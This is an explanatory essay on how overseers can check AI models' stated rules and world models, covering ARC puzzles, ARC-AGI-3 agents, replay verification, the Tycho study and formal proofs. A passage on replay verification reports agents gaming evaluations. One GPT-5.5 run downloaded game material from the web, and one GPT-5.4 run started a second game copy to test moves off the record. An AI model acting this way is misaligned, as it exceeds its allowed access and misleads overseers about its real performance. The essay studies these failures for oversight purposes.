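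The 173 people in the study didn't follow their stated numbers closely either. Those who stated a threshold first gave 60% on average but switched to the colour at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the gap to a known tendency to overestimate coverage, although the 10–20% they cite for that tendency looks too small to explain all of it. People were off by about the same amount for apples and for pentagons, so an overseer could learn to correct for the error, whereas the models' errors depended on what the picture showed.

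Newer models still have trouble using the same rule in several ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a follow-up to the ConceptARC study, gave five models the original ARC training puzzles and five further tests for each rule. The model had to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar scores on the ordinary puzzles, but Gemini passed all five further tests for 58% of the puzzles and Claude for 38%.

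Some of that drop occurs because five tests give a model five chances to fail. The follow-up also reports that when a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the program's output matched that answer only 21.1% of the time. This figure was almost certain to be low, because a correct program will seldom produce a wrong answer. The result still shows that a model can write down the right rule and then fail to use it. Each test took place in a fresh session, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its program. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) had already reported that language models did worse at applying their own rules than a conventional program that executed the same rules.

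### How people's wrong rules differ from the target

Since ConceptARC has no rules from people who got the answer wrong, it can't show how human mistakes compare with those of models. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, worked out such rules from the wrong answers themselves, using thousands of grids that people had drawn for the original ARC puzzles. Their method has three steps:

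1. Start with a program that implements the correct rule.
2. Ask a language model to edit a few lines so that the program would produce a particular person's wrong grid.
3. Run each edited program and keep it only if its output matches that grid, with up to two stray cells allowed on larger grids.

This produced at least one program for 49% of the wrong attempts that remained after the team removed likely misclicks and simple copies of the input. One puzzle asks the solver to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that makes the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

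People's mistakes often looked like this. In 45% of the attempts that the method could explain, the program applied the right operation but chose the wrong feature or value, such as "rightmost" where the rule needs "least common". The programs were also shorter than the correct ones, by 19.1% on the training puzzles. Some of this shortening occurs because the method can replace or drop lines but never add them. When the researchers ran it on correct answers, though, the programs shrank by only 5.2%.

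About 21% of people's explained mistakes matched a rule that fits some of the worked examples, and only 1.7% matched a rule that fits them all. People could therefore have caught almost all of these mistakes by checking the rule against each example. Models made broadly similar errors, but the more capable ones produced more rules that pass this check. For Qwen3.5-27B, the more accurate of the two models tested, 6.7% of explained errors matched a rule that fits every example. Models also inserted arithmetic more often, in 10–16% of errors compared with about 5% for people, similar to the sums with colour numbers in ConceptARC.

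These programs are guesses about what a person was thinking. LeGris and colleagues typically found two different programs for the same wrong grid. When they planted known errors to test the method, it recovered the exact program only about two-thirds of the time. The method also can't lengthen a program, so it would miss elaborate rules like o3's five-step procedure. We therefore can't tell from this study whether models' wrong rules are more complicated than people's.

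People also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC problems to 260 people and found that many submitted identical wrong grids. In one pattern-completion problem, 54 people got the answer right on their first attempt, but three wrong answers together were more common than the right one. An overseer will easily understand such a mistake but may also make it, and so approve the wrong rule.

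### Theories that models state during a game

A model states one rule at the end of a puzzle, but in an ARC-AGI-3 game it has to act on a theory while still forming it, so its notes can show a misunderstanding as it develops. In a May 2026 audit, ARC Prize looked for such misunderstandings in 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public game. They then had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, looked for patterns across games and models, and checked the findings by hand.

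The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turned the container by its fourth step and observed the paint pouring by its sixth, but it never combined the two into "turn the container the right way, then dip". Each observation in its notes was true, so an overseer who checked them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

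The audit calls the second failure the wrong level of abstraction from training data. The models repeatedly mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It interpreted cd82 in terms of falling sand and Flood-It, a colour-filling game. These theories are very easy to understand for anyone who knows the games they borrow from, but their level of abstraction doesn't fit the game being played.

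The third failure was winning a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character. The first level could be won despite this mistake, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus turned its rule into "click each target to fill it" and never recovered. The score rose after the first level even though the notes already contained the error that later ended the run.

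Both models scored below 0.5% on the full test, so their scores gave little sign that they were failing in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but it didn't commit to it. In ar25, a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect but went on to guess Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize describes the difference as Opus compressing its observations wrongly and GPT-5.5 failing to compress them at all. An overseer can test a single wrong theory more easily than a list of five that may include the right one, because the list doesn't show which theory the model will act on next.

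The audit doesn't count how often each of the three failures occurred, and its reviewers already knew the solutions, which makes errors easier to spot than in live use. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning by default, so the staff used separate runs in an "analysis mode" that prompted it to describe how it saw the game. Those descriptions may differ from what guided its scored runs. Later models also score much higher. ARC Prize reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter harness used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The audit is therefore better evidence of what notes can reveal than of how current models fail.

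### What the rule adds to the score

The table, calculated from the ConceptARC percentages, shows how well a stated rule predicts success. It gives how often each model's grid was correct for each type of rule the model stated, in the text version with Python.

| Type of rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Unintended | 55% | 54% | 36% |
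| Incorrect | 35% | 16% | 24% |

An unintended rule fits every worked example, but when o3 and Gemini stated one, they gave the right answer only a little more than half the time. Harder tasks may produce both more unintended rules and more wrong answers, so the rules don't necessarily cause the errors. The association is still useful to an overseer as a warning, because the stated rule is visible before anyone knows the correct answer.

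How much of that warning an overseer gets depends on what they know. Someone who only applies each rule to the worked examples would catch the incorrect rules, which came with 36% of o3's wrong answers, but not the unintended rules, which fit the examples and came with another 52%. To question an unintended rule, the overseer needs some idea of which features should matter, and a real task may have no designer to ask. An unfamiliar rule might also be better than the expected one. Beger and colleagues accept this for scientific work such as finding new patterns in protein sequences, where the goal can be to find a rule that people would never have thought of.

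A model may also not keep using a rule that has passed inspection. When the researchers ran 48 of the text tasks three times without Python, each model's overall mix of rule types stayed about the same, but it gave the same type of rule in all three runs for only 54–56% of the tasks. A model that removes the top and bottom objects in one run may sort them by size in the next, so approving its rule once doesn't guarantee that it will apply that rule to the next picture.

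## Abstractions written as programs that can be run

If a model writes its rule as a program instead of in English, a computer will apply it the same way every time, and an overseer can try it on new cases without asking the model anything. If the model's answer came from running the program, the overseer also knows that the rule produced it.

### Finding a program that fits the examples

Program synthesis means searching for a program that reproduces a set of examples. For an ARC puzzle, a solver goes through these steps:

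1. Propose a program that turns one grid into another.
2. Run it on the input of every worked example and compare the results with the outputs shown.
3. If they all match, run the program on the test input and submit the result.
4. If any of them differ, repair the program or propose a new one.

The programming language partly determines the abstraction, because a rule about shapes is much shorter in a language with a command for finding objects than in one that can only read and write single cells. LeGris and colleagues turned people's mistakes into programs using a language designed for ARC. The language comes with human-written solutions to 400 training puzzles.

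*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), by the competition's organisers, calls this approach induction and contrasts it with transduction, in which a model reads the worked examples and the new input and predicts the output grid directly. Transduction gives an overseer no rule to read. The overseer also can't use the worked examples to test the model, because it has already seen their outputs.

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained one network for each approach with the same architecture and training puzzles, but the two networks solved different kinds of puzzles. Induction did better when a rule needed exact calculation or combined several ideas, and transduction when it depended on a fuzzier visual judgement. In 2024, the best systems using only one approach scored around 40%, and every top entry combined the two. An overseer who insisted on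 programs would therefore have given up some correct answers, probably on puzzles whose rules are hard to state exactly.

Running a program on the examples is a useful but incomplete check. In Li and colleagues' tests, about 9% of the programs that reproduced every example still gave the wrong grid for the new input. These programs implement an unintended rule that happens to fit the examples.

### Libraries and refinement loops

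A solver can also create its own commands. DreamCoder, an influential system from before the era of large language models, looks for fragments that recur in the programs it has found and stores them in a library as new commands. *Neural-Guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning* describes an early attempt to use DreamCoder on ARC, in which abstractions from solved puzzles made harder puzzles solvable. LILO, a later system, combines such a library with a language model that proposes programs.

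A library shortens programs, but the reader has to learn what its functions do. If the solution to a puzzle is the single command "f37", the overseer has to look up f37, which may call f12 and f20. This effort is worthwhile if the same commands appear in the next hundred puzzles, but wasted if the overseer only has to check one. LILO also has the language model write names and descriptions for its library functions, which helps as long as the descriptions are accurate.

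By 2025, most of the progress on ARC came from what the organisers call refinement loops. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a loop that repeatedly turns one program into a slightly better one, using a feedback signal. An exploration phase produces many candidates, and a verification phase examines how they fail and passes that information to the next round. The loop ends when a program gives the right output for every worked example. Eric Pang's version writes Python and adds to a library as it goes. The company Poetiq built a loop around Gemini 3 Pro that raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Scores have since passed 90%.

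The organisers use "program" broadly, for things an overseer can't all check in the same way. Jeremy Berman's loop evolves instructions in plain English, which are easy to read. But a language model has to carry them out and may do so incorrectly, so a failed test doesn't show whether the fault is in the instructions or the execution. In other loops, the "program" is the set of numbers inside a neural network. CompressARC trains a new network of only 76,000 numbers on each puzzle, searching for the shortest description of that puzzle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Its descriptions are short and sometimes capture the rule, but they contain no named parts that a person could check.

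### Replay verification

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has to collect evidence by playing, whereas a puzzle comes with worked examples. An agent can write an executable world model, a program that predicts what the game will do next, and test it against everything that has happened so far. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes such an agent, built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One part of its world model reads the starting state from the first frame, another applies an action to a state, and a third draws a state as a frame. A separate planner uses the model to search for a winning sequence of actions.

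Replay verification checks the model as follows:

1. Take a recorded attempt at a level and build the starting state from its first frame.
2. Draw that state and compare it with the recorded frame, cell by cell.
3. Apply the next recorded action to the model's current state.
4. Compare the predicted status (still running, level completed or game over) with the recorded one. If the game is still running, draw the new state and compare every cell.
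5. Report any mismatch. Otherwise return to step 3 until the recording ends, then take the next attempt.

In symbols, let *o*₀, …, *o*ₙ be the recorded frames and *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ the actions between them. If *F* is the part of the program that applies an action, the model's states are *s*ᵢ = *F*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ), and its frames match the recording if

draw(*s*ᵢ) = *o*ᵢ for every *i* from 0 to *n*

The model computes each state from its own previous state rather than from the recorded frame, so the recording can't correct an early mistake. The test compares only the settled frame after each action, not the animations. It uses no moves in the game, and an overseer can repeat it without understanding the program.

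A perfect replay can still leave the most important question open. Suppose a player starts in column 2 of the third row from the top, and a wall fills column 5 of that row only. One program contains the rule "Right moves the player one column unless a wall is in the way". Another contains "Right moves the player one column, but never past column 4". Both handle Up the same way.

| Action | Recorded position (column, row) | Wall rule predicts | Column rule predicts |
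|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Right | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Right | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Right | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Up | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Right (not yet tried) | ? | (5, 2) | (4, 2) |

Both programs correctly predict the results of all four recorded actions, but they predict different results for the fifth. The only way to find out which is right is to try that action in the game. A person who reads the two rules would guess the first, because people know about walls and because the number 4 looks like a detail of this one room. That guess relies on the reader's own knowledge, and it would be wrong in a game with an invisible boundary.

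In the extreme case, a program could pass every replay by storing the recording and playing it back, without predicting anything. Rodionov's instructions forbid the agent to load recorded observations into its model. They allow it to patch details of a frame that it can't yet explain, but they describe each patch as "modeling debt", and the verifier prints a warning. An overseer who knew nothing about the game could read those warnings to see where the agent's understanding was incomplete.

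The first version of the agent also had a plan executor, which tested the world model during play. It predicted the result of each planned action, performed the action in the game, and abandoned the rest of the plan as soon as a frame differed from the prediction. The agent could bypass this tool and send moves directly to the game. In those cases, the world model may have been accurate without faithfully explaining why the agent chose its moves.

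Replay also can't show how the agent got its knowledge. In an early test setup, one run with GPT-5.5 appears to have identified the game and downloaded a scorecard or related material from the web. An older run with GPT-5.4 appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. Rodionov found these cases by auditing old runs, closed the loopholes and discarded the results. A world model built with either kind of help could have passed replay as well as one built without it.

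### Does writing the program improve play?

Rodionov's first agent combined a runnable model, prompts to simplify it, and replay verification, so its score didn't show which of them helped. To separate them, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions:

- **Text** keeps a written description of how the game works.
- **Code** also keeps a world model and planner as programs, which the agent can organise as it likes.
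- **Simplification** adds regular prompts to make the model simpler and more general.
- **Verification** adds a fixed layout for the programs, templates, and the replay tools.

All four versions could run Python at any time, so the text version could still write and discard quick scripts. Each version played the 25 public games once with each combination of model (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) and reasoning effort (high or xhigh), for a total of 400 playthroughs. The median playthrough across the study took about four and a half hours.

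The table gives the average RHAE, followed in brackets by token use in millions. Rodionov weights the tokens by price, so one output token counts as much as six new input tokens or 60 input tokens stored from earlier.

| Model and effort | Text | Code | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
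| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |

A better model with more time to think made the largest difference, raising the average across the four versions from 34.36 in the top row to 72.52 in the bottom one. Requiring a program did little on its own to raise the score, and the code version scored lower than the text version in three of the four settings. Rodionov suggests that with GPT-5.5, maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game.

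The verification version scored highest in all four settings. It averaged 58.3, compared with 51.5 for text, and used 2.5 times as many tokens. Its lead at the strongest setting was only 2.3 points, and a single bad run can change the average by more than that. On one game in that setting, verification scored 4.76 and text scored 90.56, which alone lowered verification's average by 3.4 points relative to text. However, the advantage is probably real, because if the four versions were equally good, verification would come first in every setting only about once in 256 tries. Replay may not explain all of the advantage, since the same version also received the fixed layout and the templates.

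The advantage shrank again when Rodionov ran updated text and verification versions with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At xhigh effort, verification completed all 183 levels and scored 98.97, while text scored 92.34 and left five levels unfinished. At maximum effort, both completed every level, and verification scored 98.77 to text's 95.97. The text version needed 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the public games came out, so its training data may have included them, and these scores might not carry over to unseen games.

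At maximum effort, requiring a tested program added 2.8 points and more than tripled the number of tokens used. A developer who cares only about the score has little reason to require one. An overseer has more reason, because notes can't be run and can become hard to read. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomed GPT-6 Astra's shorthand as an explicit symbolic model of the game, but complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that little is known about how the system works. If Astra had to turn "hub q2" into a line of code, an overseer could change the value, run the program and see the effect.

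### Asking for a simpler model

The simplification prompts require much of what a human reader would want. The first begins with the instruction to "assume the real game mechanics are simpler than the current implementation". Later prompts instruct the agent to drop any distinction that the evidence doesn't require, replace special cases with shared rules, and move facts about a single level out of the rules and into a separate list. The agent should be able to state the game's goal in one short sentence and its mechanics in a few more, and it has to keep the written description consistent with the code. In the wall example, these prompts would give the agent a reason to change the rule about column 4, because the number describes only one room.

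Scores rose by 3.4 to 8.4 points over the code version in three of the four settings, but fell by 2.9 points in the weakest, GPT-5.4 at high effort. Rodionov had expected that constant rewriting might harm an agent that hasn't yet formed a stable idea of the game, especially if it also has to invent its own program layout. An agent that half understands a mechanic may delete the part it hasn't explained because it mistakes it for clutter.

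The study doesn't test that explanation, and the drop may be due to chance. On the game ft09, the code version scored 89.57 in that setting and the simplification version scored 5.22. That gap alone changes the average by 3.4 points, which is more than the whole difference between the two versions' averages. The verification version includes the same simplification prompts and scored highest in that setting, so perhaps simplification does less harm when a replay immediately shows the agent that it has deleted something important. A version with verification but no simplification would help test this, but Rodionov didn't run one.

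No one measured whether people found the simplified programs easier to check. They probably are, since they have fewer special cases. But an agent can also shorten a program by merging two rules that only look alike, which would make the program easier to read but incorrect.

### Fixing the objects but not the rules

Rodionov's agents choose their own units for each game. The system in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) fixes part of that choice in advance by representing every state as a list of objects, each with an identity, a type and properties such as position, colour and rotation. The agent still has to work out which patches of colour form an object and which objects belong to the same type. An overseer who has learned the format for one game can use it to read the next.

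The system keeps a tally of what happened to each type of object after each action, which can reveal that the description leaves out something important. In one of Courtis and colleagues' examples, the player presses Right ten times, moves on six of them and stays put on four. The games involve no chance, so a mixed result suggests that the agent is treating different situations as the same. The system measures the mixture with

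η = H(*q*) / log *m*

where *m* is the number of different effects seen so far, *q* holds their estimated probabilities, and H is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. A value of 1 means that all effects are equally likely, and values near 0 mean that one effect almost always occurs. To avoid overconfidence on little evidence, the system adds one imaginary observation of each effect. If moving and staying are the only effects, the estimates are 7/12 and 5/12, and η is 0.98.

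The agent then proposes a new feature, whether a wall stands to the player's right. This splits the ten presses into six that moved the player and four that didn't. The average η, weighted by the number of presses, falls to 0.59. It would fall further with more presses, because the imaginary observations would matter less. The system would accept this feature, since it accepts any that lowers η by at least 0.05 and produces at least one group that is large and consistent enough. The agent has in effect found that its level of abstraction was too coarse, and an overseer can check the evidence by counting the presses in the tally again.

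These tallies also guide exploration by showing the agent which effects it has rarely tested or can't yet predict. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4 on the public games with the tallies and 58.2 without them. The agents without tallies modelled nearly all the effects they saw, but in the nine games where the two systems completed different numbers of levels, they saw only 449 distinct effects, compared with 920 for the agents with tallies. Replaying the recordings would have revealed few errors in their programs, because the missing mechanics never appeared in those recordings.

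Even when a program has to represent objects in a fixed format, its rules need not be divided up by object. Courtis and colleagues gave several versions of the system the same recording of 757 actions from one game and tested the resulting programs on situations they had not seen. The version that had to place every rule inside a type of object predicted worst, although it used more tokens on average. A rule about how several objects affect one another often belongs to no single object, and the better programs handled these interactions in a shared function. Having to choose types early also sometimes led the agent to invent the wrong ones, which took a lot of work to undo. The result comes from a single game, with five runs per version, but it suggests that an overseer can ask for familiar objects without also dictating how the program is organized.

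OPINE-World keeps notes in plain English beside the program because a program can hold only one version of the rules at a time. The notes record which observations support a hypothesis, which explanations the agent has abandoned and what it still doesn't know. On a set of five games, the full system needed fewer actions and tokens per completed level than a version without the notes. Allowing comments in the code closed part of the gap. The notes also give an overseer information that the finished program lacks. The program with the column rule doesn't mark its prediction for the fifth move as less certain than those for the first four, but a note might record that nobody has tried moving right in another row.

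### When the checker covers every case

Replay can test a program only against what has already happened, because the agent never receives the real rules of the game. Formal mathematics doesn't have this limit. A person or a model states a claim in a formal language such as Lean and writes a proof, and a checker confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones. An accepted proof of a claim about all numbers or all boards covers every one of them. Rodionov points to AlphaGeometry as a system that benefits from exact checking. In AlphaGeometry, a neural network suggests extra points and lines for a geometry problem, and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them.

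An overseer therefore doesn't need to follow the proof or trust the model that wrote it. But they have to make sure that the formal statement, including its definitions, matches what people meant. The checker can't do this because it has no information about what they meant beyond the statement itself.

The mutilated chessboard shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a model describes each square by its row *r* and column *c*, both natural numbers, and removes the corners (1, 1) and (8, 8). It then allows a domino to cover two squares whenever

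(*r*₁ − *r*₂)² + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)² = 1

Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 5 equals 0. For the squares (2, 3) and (5, 2), the formula therefore gives 0² + 1² = 1, and one domino may cover both squares although they are three rows apart. Anyone who remembers Pythagoras's theorem will read the formula as "the squares are exactly one step apart", which is what it means in ordinary algebra.

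These two squares are also both of the colour that has 32 squares left. Once the impossible domino covers them, 30 squares of each colour remain, and ordinary dominoes can cover all 60. The model could therefore prove that 31 dominoes cover the cut board. The checker would be right to accept the proof because every step would be valid, but the theorem would be about a different kind of domino.

The overseer now has a few lines to check instead of a whole proof, but checking them takes more than general mathematical knowledge. A reader who assumes subtraction works as it does in school algebra would approve the definition, and only someone who knows how Lean treats subtraction would object. It helps to test the definitions on small cases, including cases that should fail. Checking whether (2, 3) and (5, 2) count as neighbours would have exposed the problem.

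Even when the statement is right, an accepted proof may explain very little. With the definition corrected, a model could in principle carry out the whole square-by-square search inside Lean. The checker would accept both that proof and the colour argument, but only the colour argument shows why no tiling exists.

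## Agents that may choose not to write their abstraction down

A proof checker needs a proof, and Rodionov's verification agents had to keep a program that could pass replay, but most agents have no such requirement. They can win a game or repair a program without writing down their model of how it works, so the overseer has only their actions and any notes they kept.

In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) studied agents that can choose whether to write their abstraction down. Tycho is a system for playing ARC-AGI-3 games. The paper first appeared in July 2026, and a second version in November repeated the experiment with newer models.

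### Four policies for building a world model

In Tycho, only an agent called the actor can make moves in the game. It has a folder with an exact record of every frame and action so far, where it can also keep notes and run Python. The folder may contain an executable world model much like those of Rodionov's agents, with a separate function that classifies a state as ongoing, completed or game over. Whoever writes the program decides what a state contains, which may be a list of objects, a graph, a few counters or the raw grid.

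Lehmann and colleagues compared four policies for who writes this program and when:

- **No model:** the actor has the records and Python, but no world model to maintain.
- **Own model:** the actor may write and edit a world model whenever it likes.
- **Model on request:** the actor may ask a second agent, the builder, to write or repair the model. The builder also recommends a next move.
- **Automatic repair:** the software calls the builder whenever the model does badly in replay verification, and also at new levels and after a lost attempt.

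Under automatic repair, a program passes only if it matches at least 99.9% of the recorded changes. It may leave cells of a frame blank when it can't predict them, but it has to fill in at least 75%, so the builder can't satisfy the test by predicting almost nothing.

The researchers made the program optional because programs can be long, brittle and resource-intensive in games where an agent could see what to do from the screen.

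### Accurate models with lower scores

The first experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, which played the 25 public games once under each policy.

| Policy | RHAE | Levels completed (of 183) | Frames predicted correctly | Calls to the builder | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 79.07 | 157 | – | – | $6,110 |
| Own model | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | – | $7,660 |
| Model on request | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | 147 | about $6,510 |
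| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | 1,192 | about $9,020 |

The accuracy column shows how often the program that existed before an action correctly predicted the next frame. This test is strict, because one wrong cell out of 4,096 makes the whole frame wrong. By the end of the runs, the programs written on request predicted 97.2% of cells correctly but only 45.6% of frames. An overseer who relied on frame accuracy might reject a program that predicts the walls correctly but gets a move counter slightly wrong.

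The column also leaves out actions that had no working program, and under automatic repair these were nearly half of all actions. If they count as failures, accuracy falls to 45.5% for automatic repair and 13.5% for models on request. Automatic repair's programs are still far more accurate, but that policy scored about five points lower.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions are not enough for good play, but the comparison is only weak evidence that automatic repair is the worse policy. When they resampled the 25 games, the difference between the two policies ranged from 16 points in favour of models on request to 7 points against. Under automatic repair, the agent also failed to finish seven games, and in five of those it had used up its allowance of model calls. Constant repairs may have lowered the score by using up those calls, regardless of how good the resulting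 programs were.

The result for models on request matters more to an overseer. That agent did well even though its programs usually mispredicted the next frame, so much of its success must have come from something other than accurate predictions, such as its own reasoning or the parts of the programs that were right.

A short proof in the paper shows how a poor model can still support a good plan. A plan will work if, at every step, the model's predicted frame matches the real one, the next action is available, and the model is right about whether the level has ended. This holds however wrong the model is about the rest of the game. Replay tests the model on moves the agent has already made, but a new plan usually contains moves it hasn't. High replay accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a plan to succeed.

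### A correct map and an unknown goal

Level 6 of the game tu93 is a maze with hazards. The screen has 64×64 cells, but each position in the maze covers a block of them. The actor, which was writing its own model, reduced the screen to a graph of 9×13 positions. The program tracked open passages, hazards, the goal, the player's position and direction, and the number of moves left.

It left one row of the screen blank, the bar that displays the remaining moves. The bar is hard to predict because it shows a rounded version of a hidden number. With a budget of *M* moves, the number of lit cells after *n* moves is

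*p*ₙ = round(64(*M* − *n*) / *M*)

At the start of tu93, for example, the bar drops from 64 cells to 63 after one move, which fits any budget from 43 to 127 moves. A second move takes it to 61 and narrows the range to 43–51. The true budget is 50. Leaving the row blank shows a reader which part of the screen the program does not predict.

Everything the program did predict matched the recorded frames. A standard route-finding algorithm, A*, examined 189 states and returned a 13-move route that removes a red hazard on the way to the goal. The actor took the first move, and its later moves matched the route to the end of the level. This abstraction fits the task and most people would share it, because anyone can trace 13 steps on a map of rooms. As with the colours on the chessboard, the overseer still has to check that the map leaves out nothing important.

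The game sk48 went very differently. The actor could ask for a model, and the builder wrote a simulator of a gripper and blocks, which repeatedly reproduced every observed frame. But the agent had never completed a level, so the recordings contained no example of winning. Replay could test the rules of movement thoroughly, but it could show nothing about the goal except that the agent hadn't reached it yet.

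The actor and the builder therefore guessed the goal from a picture in the game's display. They tried a horizontal train of colours, then a vertical dock, then versions that also specified the gripper's position. The simulator found a long route to each arrangement, and the actor carried out the plans, but after 13 calls to the builder and 314 actions it had completed no level. In ARC Prize's audit, models had often learned what an action did without learning what it was for. A precise simulator did not solve that problem here, and may have made it worse by supplying a detailed plan for every wrong guess.

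Reading only the verification reports would have reassured an overseer. But the program defined the supposed goal in a separate function, so an overseer who read the code could have noticed that no recorded win supported that goal. If they knew the real goal, they could have corrected that function and kept the rest.

But an unknown goal doesn't explain why automatic repair scored lower overall, because its programs correctly predicted 78% of the level completions in the accuracy test, compared with 20% for programs written on request. Automatic repair also completed all eight levels of sk48, although this may have been luck, since each policy had only one run.

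### What a reader can check in the program

Lehmann and colleagues make a good case for programs. A person can read, edit and simplify a program, run it on recorded moves, and find the exact frame where it goes wrong. Because the rules and the goal are in separate functions, a person can also tell which is at fault. The researchers argue that writing the program turns a vague interpretation into something people can test, even if replaying recorded moves can't prove it right.

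They tested one program themselves by comparing it with the source code of the game ls20. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed the game using a model it wrote on request, and a reader can follow one wrong theory from start to finish in the notes from that run. The player carries a 3×3 shape, which the program stores as a number. Touching a certain tool changed the shape from 179 to 461, and the picture on the tool had the number 282. Since 179 + 282 = 461, the agent proposed that the tool adds its own number to the shape's. With nine cells, the numbers wrap around at 512, so a second touch should have given 461 + 282 − 512 = 231. The result was 413, so the agent dropped the theory.

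A reader with a calculator could also have found a mistake in those notes. According to Lehmann and colleagues, the notes describe the first change as equally consistent with bitwise OR and XOR, which would have given 443 and 425 respectively. The error did no harm, because the agent kept testing and ended up with a table of 24 shapes that is correct for every shape in the game. The source code simply cycles through six shapes, each with four possible rotations.

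The finished program reproduced all 394 of the changes used to test it, but the comparison with the source code still revealed faults. For example, the program has no rule for losing a life. In the real game, touching a tool on the first level doesn't use up a move if it makes the carried shape match the target. In the program, touching the rotation tool doesn't use up a move on any level that starts without refill rings, whether or not the shapes then match. Refill rings play no part in the real rule, so this is an unintended rule like those that models produced for ConceptARC puzzles.

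But the reader would have to find that rule in 1,319 lines of code. The agent's abstraction is almost two-thirds as long as the game's own source code, which has 2,060 lines.

### Whether the advice caused the action

Even a correct program may have had little influence on the actor's moves. Lehmann and colleagues counted how often the actor made exactly the move the builder or planner had just recommended. They also compared the actor's moves with whole plans from the planner, which searches the world model for a route to the goal. The shares from this second comparison are lower bounds, because the logs cut off long plans. The last two rows of the table come from separate runs that both scored 100.00.

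| Model and policy | Recommendations | Followed exactly | Share of all moves that matched a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, own model | 29 | 86% | 0.9% |
| Opus 4.8, model on request | 68 | 51% | 0.2% |
| Opus 4.8, automatic repair | 970 | 57% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, model on request | 644 | 98% | 59.9% |
| Opus 5, model on request | 129 | 84% | 17.6% |

With a model available on request, Opus 4.8 made 10,354 moves, received 68 recommendations and followed about half of them. Recommendations from its programs therefore can't have determined much of its play, though the actor may have learned from the programs in other ways.

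With GPT-5.6 Sol, the actor followed all 38 of the builder's recommendations in ls20. This doesn't establish that the program was in control because, as the researchers note, it doesn't show what the actor would have done without the recommendations. Both agents read the same records, and the builder starts from a file in which the actor has written down its own beliefs, so the builder may recommend a move that the actor was already going to make. For example, if a corridor has only one way out, both agents will choose it whether or not they communicate.

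To find out, someone would have to change the recommendations and see whether the moves change too. Nobody has reported doing this with Tycho, but similar tests on other systems give reason for caution. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen-3 8B to follow checklists that they had edited. On fact-checking, training raised the share of answers that matched the model's own checklists from 72% to 93%. But the share that also matched after the checklist was edited stayed about the same, at 31% before training and 29% after, so the answers depended on the checklists no more than before. On chemistry grading, that second share rose from 52% to 73%.

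Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested agents that learn from records of earlier attempts and from short summaries of the lessons. Damaging the records usually lowered success rates, but replacing the summaries with irrelevant text or strings of symbols mostly made little difference. One system had only summaries. Removing them lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but putting meaningless symbols in their place had almost no effect.

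A comparison of agents with and without summaries would therefore have made the summaries look useful, even though their content seems to have mattered little. Tycho's comparison of policies with and without a world model has the same weakness. The cases differ in that many of the summaries were vague, while a program makes specific predictions. Zhao and colleagues also measured success rather than individual moves, so they could have missed changes in behaviour that didn't affect the result.

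An agent can also fail to act on information it already has. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in a 9×9 maze with a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

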